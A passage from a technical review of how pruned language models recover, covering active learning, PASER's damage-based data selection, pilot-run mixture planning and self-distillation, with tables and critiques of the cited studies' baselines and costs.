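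Filtering also makes selection faster. On the translation data, five rounds of uncertainty sampling took 46 hours with the whole pool and just under 12 with the filtered quarter. A random quarter was slightly faster, so the time saved comes from having fewer examples to score.

These results don't measure how many labels active learning saves over random sampling, because active learning chose the labelled examples in every row of the table. For translation, two ways of choosing the same number of examples can lead to scores more than five points apart. For classification, where the models already score above 92, the choice of pool or method makes little difference.

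### When one model selects and another learns

Active learning picks examples to suit the model used to select them. In 2019, Lowell and colleagues collected labels with one model and trained a different model on them. The second model did not consistently do better than the same model trained on randomly chosen examples. This matters in practice because labelled data usually stay in use after the model they were collected for has been replaced.

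This is less of a concern for the Mixtral experiment, where the pruned model both chose the examples and learned from them, but it would matter if a developer used a cheaper model to select examples. Kousar, Bhatti and Moon (2026) tested a method for this case, PruneFuse, mainly on image classification. It removes channels from an untrained network, trains the resulting small network on the labels collected so far, and uses it to select the next batch. At the end, it copies the small network's trained weights into the matching positions of the full network and trains the full network on all the selected examples.

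The selector and the learner share a structure, which is meant to keep them similar. Kousar and colleagues give an upper bound on the difference between the full network's average loss on the selected examples and its average loss on the whole dataset. The bound is the sum of the selection method's own error and a term that grows with the mismatch between the two networks. A small difference would make the selected examples representative but not necessarily useful, because uncertainty sampling is designed to pick unrepresentative examples.

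On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the full network was trained with half the training set labelled. It reached 67.9% accuracy when a network with half its channels removed chose which examples to label, and 66.7% when a full-sized network chose them. When the selecting network had 80% of its channels removed, accuracy was 65.9%. Selecting with the half-sized network took about a quarter of the computation needed with the full-sized one.

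These accuracies reflect both how well the data was selected and the benefit of the copied weights. Kousar and colleagues also tested an older method that copies no weights. A small, separate network selects the data and is then discarded, and the full network is trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this method stayed within half a point of selection by the full network at all five label budgets and was ahead at two. At least for images, a smaller model can choose data about as well as a larger one.

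That answers only half of the question about pruned language models. Kousar and colleagues removed the channels before training, so their small networks never lost anything they had learned. The pruned Mixtral lost most of its experts after training, so it could be confident about things it no longer handles correctly. PruneFuse therefore tests the effect of a network being small, but not of it being damaged. Its baseline is also active learning, done by a full-sized network, so the comparison shows savings in computation but not how many labels random sampling would have needed.

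### How far benchmarks can settle the matter

Active learning has a mixed record in large benchmarks of traditional classifiers. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier ones. In a small 2013 study with four datasets, random sampling beat most active-learning methods in 89% of the experiments. A 2018 comparison on 47 datasets found that active learning had no consistent advantage over random sampling. A 2023 study repeated an earlier benchmark, and many of its results differed from the original's. It found that over half the methods had no significant advantage over random sampling. Three surveys rank uncertainty-based methods first, but each recommends a different method.

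Gonsior and colleagues blame the number of choices that go into an active learning experiment, including the datasets, the model, the batch size, the starting examples and the measure of success. They ran more than 4.6 million combinations of these choices and report that even the way a programmer implements a given method has a surprising influence on the results. A published margin between active learning and random sampling therefore applies to one set-up, and a small change to that set-up can reverse it. Most of this evidence comes from models much simpler than a language model, so the percentages should not be applied directly to language models.

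The random baseline is often at a disadvantage. Jukić and Šnajder criticise experiments that train the model differently for active learning and random sampling, as may have happened with Mixtral. The order of the examples can also matter. In the translation experiments, shuffling the same examples changed the scores more than replacing them did. Active learning imposes an order because the model sees the first batch before the second. Order should matter less with thousands of labels than with 100, but a fair test would still give the model the random sample in batches of the same size.

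Simulated labelling may bias the comparison in the other direction. Margatina and Aletras argued in 2023 that experiments on ready-made datasets might understate what active learning can do. The data in them has usually been cleaned and carefully chosen, so even a random sample is good training data. A raw pool contains more duplicates and irrelevant material, and random sampling would waste labels on them. Active learning could waste labels there too, as the translation results from the unfiltered pool suggest, so the direction of the bias probably depends on the selection method.

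### The Mixtral tasks

Active learning's 1.8-point margin on GLUE with the Mixtral model is believable. The tests are classification tasks, the label budget is well above the level at which Jukić and Šnajder found consistent gains, and the model trains repeatedly during the loop. With good training, active learning should win under these conditions. Winning with 40% fewer labels is a stronger claim, and the classification studies here don't directly support it. The GLUE tests also lack the rare classes that make very large savings easy to explain.

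The equally large margin on XSum is more surprising. In the translation experiments, the two larger models gained about 0.2 ChrF points on average with equal budgets. The two results do not contradict each other, because XSum was scored with ROUGE, a different scale, and results from a budget of 100 sentences are little guide to results from 12,000 summaries. The study of teacher-written answers shows that savings of around 40% are possible when a model learns to generate text. But the XSum result comes from a single run with a plain entropy score and no filter against outliers, and the generation studies give most reason to repeat results like that before believing them. These studies do not apply to WikiText-103, where there are no labels to save.

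## Choosing recovery data by what pruning damaged

Entropy shows where a pruned model is unsure of its answer. Anyone who still has the original model can also measure where pruning changed the answers, then train mainly on the kinds of examples where the two models differ most.

The two measures can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. In the earlier sarcasm example, the pruned model gives a sarcastic negative review a 0.95 probability of being positive, so uncertainty sampling would not select it. If the original model gave it 0.10, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.62, on a scale from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. For a mixed review that both models put at 0.52, the entropy is close to its maximum and the divergence is zero.

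PASER, a method by He and colleagues, applies this idea. It chooses from examples that already have answers, so it can reduce training but not annotation.

### How PASER chooses examples

Selection starts with a large collection of instructions with answers. For this, He and colleagues mostly use Alpaca, which contains 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. They train on a fifth of those examples.

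PASER first groups the instructions by meaning. A small language model turns each instruction into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors, usually into 8 to 12 clusters. One cluster contains factual questions, another translation and grammar, and another logic and arithmetic. PASER treats each cluster as a separate ability, but this is an assumption, since instructions with similar wording can depend on different weights.

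The next step measures the damage. Both models read every instruction with its answer, and at each token of the answer they give probabilities for what comes next. PASER computes the divergence between the two sets of probabilities and averages it over the answer. The average over all the examples in cluster k is that cluster's damage, dₖ. With a budget of B examples and K clusters, cluster k gets

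nₖ = B · dₖ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K)

examples, rounded down. The table applies the formula to a budget of 10,400, a fifth of Alpaca, with three invented clusters.

| Cluster | Average divergence | Share of budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.10 | 15% | 1,600 |
| Factual questions | 0.15 | 23% | 2,400 |
| Arithmetic | 0.40 | 62% | 6,400 |

An equal split would give each cluster about 3,467 examples. The formula doesn't depend on cluster size, so the quota for a small, badly damaged cluster can exceed the number of examples in it. PASER then takes all of them and leaves the rest of the quota unused.

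Within a cluster, PASER gives the highest scores to short examples with high divergence. It divides each example's divergence by the logarithm of its estimated training compute, which it takes to be the square of the example's length in tokens. Length has little influence on the ranking. A 400-token example has 16 times the estimated compute of a 100-token example, but at the same divergence its score is only 23% lower.

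Finally, a filter rejects examples that might conflict with those already chosen. It extracts key phrases from each example and rejects the example if two of its phrases have both appeared before but never together. In an illustration from He and colleagues, the filter has accepted one text on quantum computing and another on deep learning. It then rejects a question and answer about using quantum computers to speed up deep learning, although the answer is cautious and contradicts neither text. The filter therefore detects new combinations of topics rather than contradictions, and it would accept a false statement on a new topic.

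PASER has to run the original model over the entire collection once. Someone who has only the pruned version can't use PASER, and someone whose hardware is too small for the original would have to rent a larger machine.

### What PASER recovered

He and colleagues pruned LLaMA2-7B in four ways and averaged its accuracy over seven common-sense reasoning tests. The original model scored 62.91. *LLM-Pruner* (2023) and SliceGPT each removed 25% of the model's structure. Wanda set two in every four neighbouring weights to zero, and SparseGPT set half the weights to zero in no fixed pattern. Each score is an average over five runs. The version without damage targeting draws an equal number of random examples from each cluster and keeps the filter.

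| Pruning method | Pruned, no training | All of Alpaca | Random fifth | PASER without damage targeting | PASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner | 57.78 | 35.64 | 47.69 | 60.26 | 61.10 |
| SliceGPT | 54.27 | 57.17 | 55.54 | 62.68 | 64.31 |
| Wanda | 54.39 | 58.73 | 56.63 | 61.23 | 62.02 |
| SparseGPT | 59.93 | 58.83 | 57.57 | 62.49 | 62.78 |

PASER has the highest score in every row. Its recovered fraction is 0.65 with LLM-Pruner and 1.16 with SliceGPT, where the pruned model scored higher than the original after retraining. The original was not trained on the same examples, so some of this gain may be ordinary learning rather than recovery.

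PASER also outperformed random selection on other models and tasks. When He and colleagues pruned Mixtral 8x7B by 25% with LLM-Pruner, its average score fell from 72.04 to 61.56. Training on random data raised it to 63.75, recovering 21% of the loss, while training on data chosen by PASER raised it to 70.87, recovering 89%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a model pruned with LLM-Pruner solved 3.4% at the first attempt. Training raised this to 6.2% with random data and 14.4% with PASER.

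Damage targeting explains only a small part of PASER's lead over random selection. In the table, it adds 0.3 to 1.6 points, while the whole lead is 5 to 13 points. In a separate test, He and colleagues kept the ranking within clusters but gave every cluster the same budget, which scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than allocating in proportion to damage. Removing the filter, or replacing the clusters with random groups, lowered the score by at most 2.4 points. No single component comes close to explaining the 13-point lead with LLM-Pruner, which suggests that something was wrong with the random baseline.

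### The collapse on Alpaca

After training on all of Alpaca, the model pruned with LLM-Pruner scored an average of 35.64 over five runs. Guessing would score about 36, because three of the seven tests offer two possible answers and the other four normally offer four. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 736. For the average score to be this low, nearly all the runs must have failed.

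He and colleagues blame the data, arguing that Alpaca contains irrelevant and conflicting examples and that a pruned model has too little capacity to fit them all. But *LLM-Pruner* reports an average of 59.23 on the same seven tests after training on 50,000 samples with the same LoRA rank, learning rate and number of passes. The scores are not directly comparable because *LLM-Pruner* used a different LLaMA model, pruned to 5.4 billion parameters, but its performance did not collapse.

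Other results from He and colleagues also count against their explanation. The same data improved the models pruned with SliceGPT and Wanda. It also raised LLaMA2-13B's average from 48.86 to 56.40 after LLM-Pruner had removed half of the model. The pruned LLaMA2-7B scored 58.44 when it was trained on Alpaca to match the original model's probabilities instead of the dataset's answers.

The collapse also conflicts with another result. He and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B on CommonsenseQA, again pruned by 25% with LLM-Pruner and trained on all of Alpaca, and training raised the score from 48.47 to 57.50. A model reduced to guessing on seven reasoning tests should not gain nine points on an eighth. The two results may come from different training runs, and a fault in one run seems a more likely cause of the collapse than the data.

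The collapse also disappears with LaMini, which has 2.58 million examples. The LLM-Pruner model scored 62.68 after training on all of them, 60.93 after training on a random 4%, and 63.79 after training on 4% chosen by PASER. He and colleagues suggest that LaMini contains a smaller proportion of conflicting examples. However, they also halved the learning rate for LaMini, which alone could have prevented the collapse.

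A weak random baseline exaggerates the benefit of any method compared with it. Training on the random fifth of Alpaca left the LLM-Pruner model at 47.69, ten points worse than no training. PASER therefore leads random selection by 13.4 points, although it improved the pruned model by only 3.3. In the two settings where random data helped this model, PASER's lead was about three-quarters smaller, at 3.2 points when the model was trained to match the original model's probabilities on Alpaca and 2.9 points when it was trained on LaMini.

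This would distort a claimed saving in examples even more. If random data only make a model worse, no number of random examples will bring it to the target score, so any method that improves the model at all will appear to save 100% of the examples.

This problem does not affect the SliceGPT results in the same way. Randomly selected data slightly improved the model pruned with SliceGPT, and PASER's lead was 8.8 points with Alpaca and 9.1 with LaMini. PASER may well choose better training data than random selection, but the LLM-Pruner result on Alpaca is not a reliable measure of how much better.

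### Damage is not the same as recoverability

Allocating data by damage makes sense if training can restore the most damaged abilities. He et al. acknowledge that it cannot restore some of them. If pruning has removed the parts of the model that an ability depends on, more data will do little to restore it, yet the formula still gives that ability the largest share.

The best data for restoring a damaged ability may also come from other kinds of task. When Salim and colleagues pruned Llama models and tested them on maths problems, training on general instructions recovered slightly more of the lost performance than training on more maths problems did. The gains were tiny, but they fit the researchers' view that performance fell partly because the models failed to answer properly.

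Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tested whether it helps to estimate recoverability before dividing up the data. They removed whole layers from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters: two of 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then measured retention, a model's score divided by the original model's, for six abilities.

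Mathematics and function calling (writing a correct request to another program) collapsed in all four models, keeping at most 0.07 and 0.05 of their original scores, respectively. Instruction following kept 0.20 to 0.66, and structured output (producing data in a required format) kept 0.04 to 0.49. General knowledge and the handling of unsafe requests seemed to hold up better, at 0.57 to 0.87, but a model can score well above zero on those tests by chance. Corrected for this, the pruned Llama model's knowledge score was no better than guessing, although its original score had been only 0.07 above chance.

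Instruction following failed first in Salim and colleagues' experiments, but here it survived better than mathematics. The difference may be because they narrowed the layers of a larger model instead of removing layers. Format problems still played a large part in the new results. Only 6% of the pruned Llama model's function calls were readable as calls, and none of the pruned Qwen model's were.

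### Planning the mixture with pilot runs

For recovery, Dhoka and colleagues assembled six pools of training data, five for particular abilities and one general, with up to 1,000 examples each. The original models wrote the answers, and automatic checks removed those that failed to show the skill. The researchers compared three ways of dividing a budget of 1 million training tokens among the pools. The uniform mixture gives every pool the same share. The damage-proportional mixture uses PASER's allocation formula, but measures damage by lost test scores instead of divergence and omits the rest of the method. A planner sets the third mixture after running small experiments to estimate how much each ability would gain.

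The planner trains the pruned model on each pool separately, with 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 tokens. It also makes three runs of 300,000 tokens on the uniform mixture, to decide which weights to train. These 21 pilot runs use 6 × 430,000 + 3 × 300,000 tokens, or 3.48 million in total. To the results for each ability, the planner fits a saturating curve:

r(x) = rₚ + a · (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here r(x) is the retention after x relevant tokens, rₚ is the retention straight after pruning, a is the largest possible gain, and τ sets the speed of recovery. The model makes 63% of the gain in the first τ tokens and 95% in the first 3τ. Tokens from other pools count towards x with weights that the planner estimates. The planner then searches for the mixture with the highest total predicted retention, using at most 600,000 tokens from each pool. A second version doesn't count gains beyond the original model's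 scores.

The first number in each table cell is mean retention over the six abilities, with values above 1 counted as 1. The second is retention in mathematics, the weakest ability in all these runs. For each number, the planned column shows the better result from the planner's two versions.

| Model | Uniform, 1M tokens | Damage-proportional, 1M tokens | Planned, 1M tokens after 3.48M for pilots | Uniform, 4.48M tokens |
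|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 / 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.43 | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.62 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.19 | 0.64 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.77 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.79 / 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.74 / 0.21 | 0.77 / 0.31 | 0.76 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.37 |

When each mixture has 1 million tokens, none has a clear overall advantage. The damage-proportional mixture has a slightly higher mean than the uniform one for two models and a slightly lower one for the other two. Planning raised maths retention for Llama and OLMo but not for Qwen or SmolLM2. Part of the Llama gain probably came from training different weights, because a single run that made that change but kept the uniform mixture reached 0.49.

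The important control is in the last column, where the uniform mixture gets the 3.48 million tokens that the planner used on its pilots, so both sides train on 4.48 million in total. The uniform mixture then does better than every planned version, for every model and on both measures.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. Dhoka and colleagues made three training runs per method and tested the differences in two ways, correcting for the number of comparisons. None of the differences in mean retention was significant. When they allowed only for the choice of test questions, the longer uniform run was significantly better at mathematics than the planner's first version for Qwen, SmolLM2 and OLMo. When they also allowed for variation between training runs, only the SmolLM2 result remained significant. Under this stricter test, the planner's only significant gain in mathematics over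 the 1-million-token uniform run was for OLMo. The data therefore show no benefit from planning for the same amount of training, but they don't rule out a small one.

The planner failed mainly because its pilots were too short to distinguish an ability that recovers slowly from one that barely recovers at all. For Qwen and SmolLM2, the fitted curves capped the gain in maths retention at 0.10 and 0.04, so the planner gave mathematics only 4% to 12% of the budget. Yet the longer uniform runs reached 0.29 and 0.34. For Llama, the curve overestimated recovery. The fitted τ was 530,000 tokens, so even the longest maths pilot covered only 43% of the predicted gain. The curve predicted full recovery for the 4.48-million-token uniform run, which reached 0.58.

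Optimising an average can also hide losses. For Qwen, the planner allocated no tokens to the safety pool, and the recovered model refused 50% of unsafe requests, compared with 97% for the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests, 6% instead of 51%. The safety score averages the results for the two kinds of request, so retention was 0.99.

These results come from small models, one pruning method and recovery data that closely resemble the tests. For example, the maths pool uses GSM8K training problems, and the maths test uses GSM8K test problems. Each ability had only 150 to 300 test questions, so its retention is uncertain by about 0.1. Dhoka and colleagues added the 4.48-million-token control after seeing the results at 1 million tokens, and describe that comparison as exploratory. They did not try the obvious alternative of giving mathematics a large share of the data without running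 any pilots.

### Charging selection for what it consumes

Any selection method can be checked with this control, which gives the baseline the resources that selection used and repeats the comparison. PASER reports that training takes 84 minutes on all of Alpaca and 27 minutes on its selected examples, a saving of 68%. That figure leaves out the nearly six minutes spent choosing the examples. Including them reduces the saving to 61%.

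The 61% saving is relative to training on the full dataset. Training on a random fifth of the data would also be much faster than that, and it needs no selection step. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, it would take about 17 minutes, roughly half of PASER's total. He and colleagues state that training on PASER's selection is faster than training on random data, which is hard to reconcile with these times.

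Pilot runs can still be worthwhile when a decision has large consequences. Dhoka and colleagues used three of their 21 pilots to choose between LoRA in every layer, LoRA only next to the removed layers, and full fine-tuning of the last three layers. Those pilots used 0.9 million tokens and ranked the first and last of these options correctly for all four models. For three of the models, training only the last three layers would have lowered mean retention by 0.05 to 0.18, while no choice of mixture changed it by more than about 0.03.

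When labels are scarce, PASER has the disadvantage of needing answers to all 52,000 Alpaca examples before it can choose 10,400 to train on. Training on a random 10,400 would need only a fifth as many answers. A developer could also compare the original and pruned models on unlabelled inputs and send annotators the ones where the models differ most. PASER does not work this way, and anyone able to run the original model could have it write the answers instead of annotators.

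The planner's pilots need few extra labels, because they draw on the same pools as the final run and add only 360 test questions, 60 per ability, to measure the gains. They are also cheap to run for models this small. Training 1.5 billion parameters on 3.48 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which is minutes of work for a data-centre GPU and probably less than a dollar in rent. If specialists charge several dollars per label, a plan that saved even a few labels would pay for its pilots. But Dhoka and colleagues did not test whether planning reduces the number of labels needed.

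When labels are the main expense, comparing methods at equal numbers of labels therefore matters more than comparing them at equal numbers of training tokens. But the baseline can benefit from extra computation too. The 4.48-million-token run went through every pool at least one and a half times, so a large part of the extra training repeated earlier examples. A developer with enough computation for pilot runs could also make more passes over a random sample, so a fair test would train the baseline until its score stops improving.

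## Using the original model as the labeller

Self-distillation uses the original model instead of annotators to label the training data. The original model answers a set of prompts, and the pruned model trains on those answers. This is a special case of distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student model before pruning.

### Written answers, distributions and corrections

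In the simplest version, the pruned model trains on the original model's written answers as if a person had supplied them. The original has to run only once, and the developer can store its answers as ordinary text.

A written answer contains one token per position, but the original model computed a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the original gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.08, while the pruned model gives them 0.50 and 0.45. The written answer contains only "Canberra". Training on the full distribution also sets a target for "Sydney". At each position, it reduces the divergence

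D = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v, p is the original model's probability and q the pruned model's. D is zero when the two models agree completely.

Both versions train the pruned model on text that it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If it has just written "Sydney", neither version has trained it on what should come next. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the pruned model write the answers. The original model then computes next-token probabilities at every position in those answers, and the pruned model trains to match them. Nobody has to write reference answers, but the original model has to run throughout training. Salim and colleagues used this method in their short recovery runs, with a larger model from another family as the teacher.

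### Why the original model's answers can suit recovery

The original model assigns high probability to the tokens in its own answers, and the pruned model keeps most of the original's weights, so training on those answers can concentrate on the predictions that pruning changed. A person's answer may be just as correct but differ in wording and layout, so some of the training goes into imitating a new style. Learning that style can also damage abilities that the training data do not cover, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

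Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea on pruned language models in *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*. They removed up to 10 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained the rest with LoRA on 50,000 examples from OpenMathInstruct, a set of maths problems with solutions. They trained one version on the dataset's solutions and the other on solutions that the original model had rewritten. The table shows the average score over six tests. The original model averaged 69.40.

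| Layers removed | No training | Dataset's solutions | Original model's rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.22 | 59.59 | 65.51 |
| 6 | 51.82 | 56.68 | 63.33 |
| 10 | 46.39 | 47.58 | 55.91 |

With two layers removed, training on the dataset's solutions did more damage than the pruning. Even the GSM8K score fell, from 67.39 to 44.95, although the training data were maths problems. Training on the rewritten solutions instead raised it to 69.97. With six layers removed, the recovered fraction was 0.65 after training on the rewritten solutions and 0.28 after training on the dataset's. The benefit was much smaller for Mistral-7B, where the fractions were 0.19 and 0.08.

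The experiment does not compare the original model with human annotators, because another language model wrote OpenMathInstruct's solutions. The experiment also needed reference answers, because the original model saw each reference solution before rewriting it, and the researchers kept the new version only if its final answer matched.

Thangarasa and colleagues also report that larger datasets restored more of the lost performance, and that the 50,000 maths examples worked best of the datasets they tried. But the datasets differed in content as well as size, and the tests in that comparison included GSM8K, which favours maths data.

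Correct answers may matter less in on-policy distillation. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on small unpruned models with sets of 7,000 maths problems. Distilling from a teacher that had received extra reinforcement learning helped the student even when the teacher had failed every problem in the set. When the teacher had the same kind of training as the student, distillation did not help, even if the teacher had solved every problem. A pruned model and its original may behave differently from these teacher-student pairs, but the result suggests that a developer need not discard every prompt the original gets wrong.

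Self-distillation should also make the recovered fraction easier to interpret. The original model's unedited answers contain little information that wasn't already in that model, so a pruned model's gains from training on them are more likely to be recovery than new learning.

### Correcting the pruned model's own answers

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the three versions on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in *ShortOPD*. They removed 9 of the 36 layers from each model, which left it almost unable to write a usable answer. They then trained the pruned models on a mixture of maths, programming and general prompts. Each score in the table is an average over eight tests, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

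| Training target | 4B | 4B, thinking | 8B | 8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.17 | 73.75 | 76.05 | 77.34 |
| None (pruned model) | 5.71 | 5.21 | 5.39 | 5.30 |
| Answers in the datasets | 21.19 | 18.75 | 21.83 | 35.46 |
| Answers written by the original | 28.60 | 29.21 | 31.86 | 33.90 |
| Original's distributions on fixed text | 30.52 | 35.13 | 30.51 | 33.94 |
| On-policy distillation | 48.46 | 55.48 | 42.84 | 53.71 |

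The original model's written answers worked better than the datasets' answers in three of the four cases. The exception was the 8B thinking model, where the datasets' answers came with reasoning that the original model had written, so the two kinds of training data were more alike. Full distributions added little to written answers, except for the 4B thinking model. On-policy distillation was ahead by 11 to 20 points.

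That lead probably overstates the benefit of correcting the pruned model's own text. All methods ran for 710 steps with 64 prompts per step, or about 45,000 prompts, but on-policy distillation used eight answers to each prompt while the other methods used one. The 4B thinking model also received an extra 117 steps of on-policy training on maths. More training helps, since two further passes through the prompts raised the 4B model's average from 48.46 to 55.41. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for the other methods with the same extra passes.

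The researchers also trained the same pruned models with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that reward correct final answers. These methods and on-policy distillation all used the same 29,585 maths and programming prompts, with eight answers per prompt. On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 0.00 after PPO, 0.91 after GRPO and 58.68 after distillation. A badly damaged model almost never produces a correct answer for PPO or GRPO to reward, whereas the original model's probabilities provide a correction at every token. PPO and GRPO also needed correct answers or program tests for the prompts, while distillation needed neither.

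The researchers argue that pruning makes good answers less likely without erasing them. When they removed only four layers from the 4B model, the pruned model solved 49% of the GSM8K problems in a single attempt, but it solved 91% at least once in 64 attempts. The original model solved 88% in one attempt. The argument is weaker for code, because the pruned model solved only 20% of the HumanEval programming problems in 64 attempts, while the original solved 75% in one.

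Repetition makes early on-policy training wasteful. With nine layers removed, the 4B model ended 84% of its answers to a set of test prompts in a loop. Once a loop has begun, the original model also predicts that it will continue, so there is almost nothing to correct. The average divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.0014 on repeated tokens and 0.051 on others.

ShortOPD, the researchers' method, therefore lowers the maximum answer length while loops are common and raises it again as loops become rarer. Training the 4B model this way took 8.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 11.1 hours at a fixed maximum length, and the scores were nearly the same. On-policy training also did better than training on distributions when the researchers narrowed the layers instead of removing them, or did both, but its lead was then only 5 to 10 points.

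### A coding model with a quarter of its experts

Self-distillation can also help after developers delete experts from a mixture-of-experts model. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of the model's 40 layers has 256 experts, eight of which are used per token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Jha chose which experts to keep with REAP, using 2,047 prompts, mostly about programming. Scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain 164 and 378 Python problems, are the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt.

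| Experts kept per layer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (original) | 0.890 | 0.772 |
| 128 | 0.896 | 0.728 |
| 64 | 0.787 | 0.659 |
| 64, after self-distillation | 0.841 | 0.685 |

Removing half the experts caused no detectable loss on HumanEval+, but it lowered the MBPP+ score by a statistically significant 4.5 points. Perplexity on general conversation also rose from 5.2 to 12.0. As in the few-shot experiments on DeepSeek-R1, the choice of experts mattered a lot. When the half was chosen at random, the model scored 0.311 on HumanEval+.

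To restore the version with 64 experts per layer, Jha reused the 2,047 prompts. The original model answered all of them, without anyone having to write or correct an answer. Of these exchanges, 1,863 were short enough for training.

After pruning, the model solved 17 fewer problems on HumanEval+ and 43 fewer on MBPP+. Training recovered 9 and 10 of these, or fractions of 0.52 and 0.23. Together that is 19 out of 60, or 32%, so describing the result as recovering "the majority of the lost capability" overstates it.

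Even this gain is uncertain. Across both tests, the trained model solved 43 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and neither test shows a significant gain by itself. Overlap between the training prompts and the tests doesn't seem to explain the gain, because only one of the 43 newly solved problems shared a long passage with the training data. The model improved much more clearly on general text, where its perplexity fell from 30.9 to 9.4. Jha tested one set of prompts on one model, so the results don't show whether more prompts would have closed the rest of the gap.

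### A translation model with a third of its experts

Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) used about five times as many prompts in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*. They pruned GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 experts per layer and uses four per token. They kept the experts with the most router weight on translation tasks, and kept more experts in the layers that seemed most specialised by language. They scored translations with xCOMET, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1, and counted malformed or missing translations as zero.

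Without any training, removing half the experts lowered the average score from .942 to .930, and removing 68.75% lowered it to .859. The original model then translated English passages into German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, and the model with 68.75% of its experts removed was trained on 10,000 of these translations. Its score rose to .904, so the recovered fraction of the lost score was 0.54. The fraction was also 0.54 on a second test set, WMT24++.

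Martin and colleagues compared distillation with fine-tuning on human translations from FLORES, a multilingual collection that also supplied the main test sentences. They concluded that distillation is more effective. The table shows averages for the five languages, calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Experts removed | No training | Human translations | Original model's translations |
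|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | .859 | .911 | .904 |
| 75% | – | .902 | .902 |
| 81.25% | – | .874 | .890 |
| 87.5% | 0 | .833 | .871 |

Distillation did better only when more than three-quarters of the experts were missing. With 68.75% removed, human translations were slightly ahead. The comparison is also uneven, because a separate model was trained for each language on about 1,000 human translations, while a single model was trained for all five languages on the original model's translations, about 2,000 per language. The human translations came from the same collection as the test, which gave them an advantage. There were more of the original model's translations, which may explain their lead after heavy pruning, but the ability to produce more examples cheaply is also one of the main attractions of self-distillation.

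At 87.5% pruning, only four experts per layer remained, and every token used all of them, as in the two-expert Mixtral model. Before training, this model produced no valid translations. After training, it scored .871, a recovered fraction of 0.92, but it was still further from the original than the 68.75% version.

Training may have helped so much because the pruned models had kept more translation ability than their scores suggested. They often got stuck in a loop or left out the final answer, but the translations they completed could still score well. Martin and colleagues conclude that recovery mainly restores stable behaviour, and they prefer the original model's translations as training data because these do not introduce a new style. However, the completed translations may have been the easier ones, so their quality is only weak evidence of how well the pruned models could have translated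 the rest.

### Whether adapters are enough

The two expert-pruning studies differ on how many weights must change for the model to recover. Martin and colleagues trained all the surviving weights, stating that less compute-intensive methods such as LoRA are "insufficient to recover entire pruned parameter blocks", but they report no experiment that tests this. Jha left the surviving routed experts unchanged. He trained the routers in full and added LoRA matrices of rank 64 (their narrower dimension) to the attention blocks and the shared expert. This changed 0.86% of the model's parameters and took less than three hours on a desktop-sized machine.

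Jha attributes the disagreement to a difference between coding and translation. But the studies also used different models, pruning levels and amounts of data, and neither compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same pruned model. The shared expert, which GPT-OSS-20B lacks, may also matter because it gives LoRA a place to make up for missing experts on every token.

LoRA can sometimes restore a substantial part of the performance lost when whole layers are removed. Thangarasa and colleagues removed six layers from Llama and reached a recovered fraction of 0.65 with LoRA. Dhoka and colleagues found that applying LoRA to every layer usually worked better than fully training the last three layers. Full fine-tuning of the whole model might still have recovered more.

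Software errors may also explain some of LoRA's failures. Jha twice found that he had tested the model without its recovery training. In one case, the software had rounded away the small changes when it merged the LoRA matrices into the model. If he had not checked the saved weights, he might have concluded that the method did not work.

### What choosing prompts could still save

Anyone who can run the original model can use it to label the recovery data, so they need prompts but no human labels. In the Mixtral experiment, the attacker already has a pool of unlabelled inputs, and running the original model over it once would label them all. The original's accuracy on GLUE is 86.1%, so about one in seven of these labels would be wrong. But a pruned model that reproduced them perfectly would also score 86.1%, compared with the 83.9% that active learning reached with 6,000 correct labels. Guha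 Neogi and colleagues did not test this alternative.

Human labels are still necessary if the original model is poor at the task. They are also useful for testing, because comparing the pruned model's answers with the original's cannot reveal mistakes that both models make.

The prompts must cover the abilities the developer wants to restore. Zhang and colleagues repeated their recovery of the 4B model three times, each time replacing one of the three kinds of prompt with more of the other two while keeping the number of prompts and training steps the same. Judges scored the model's answers on Alpaca, a test of general instructions, from 1 to 10.

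| Prompts used | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (code) | Alpaca (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 62.70 | 43.90 | 4.68 |
| No maths | 8.04 | 28.66 | 3.96 |
| No code | 58.45 | 0.61 | 4.47 |
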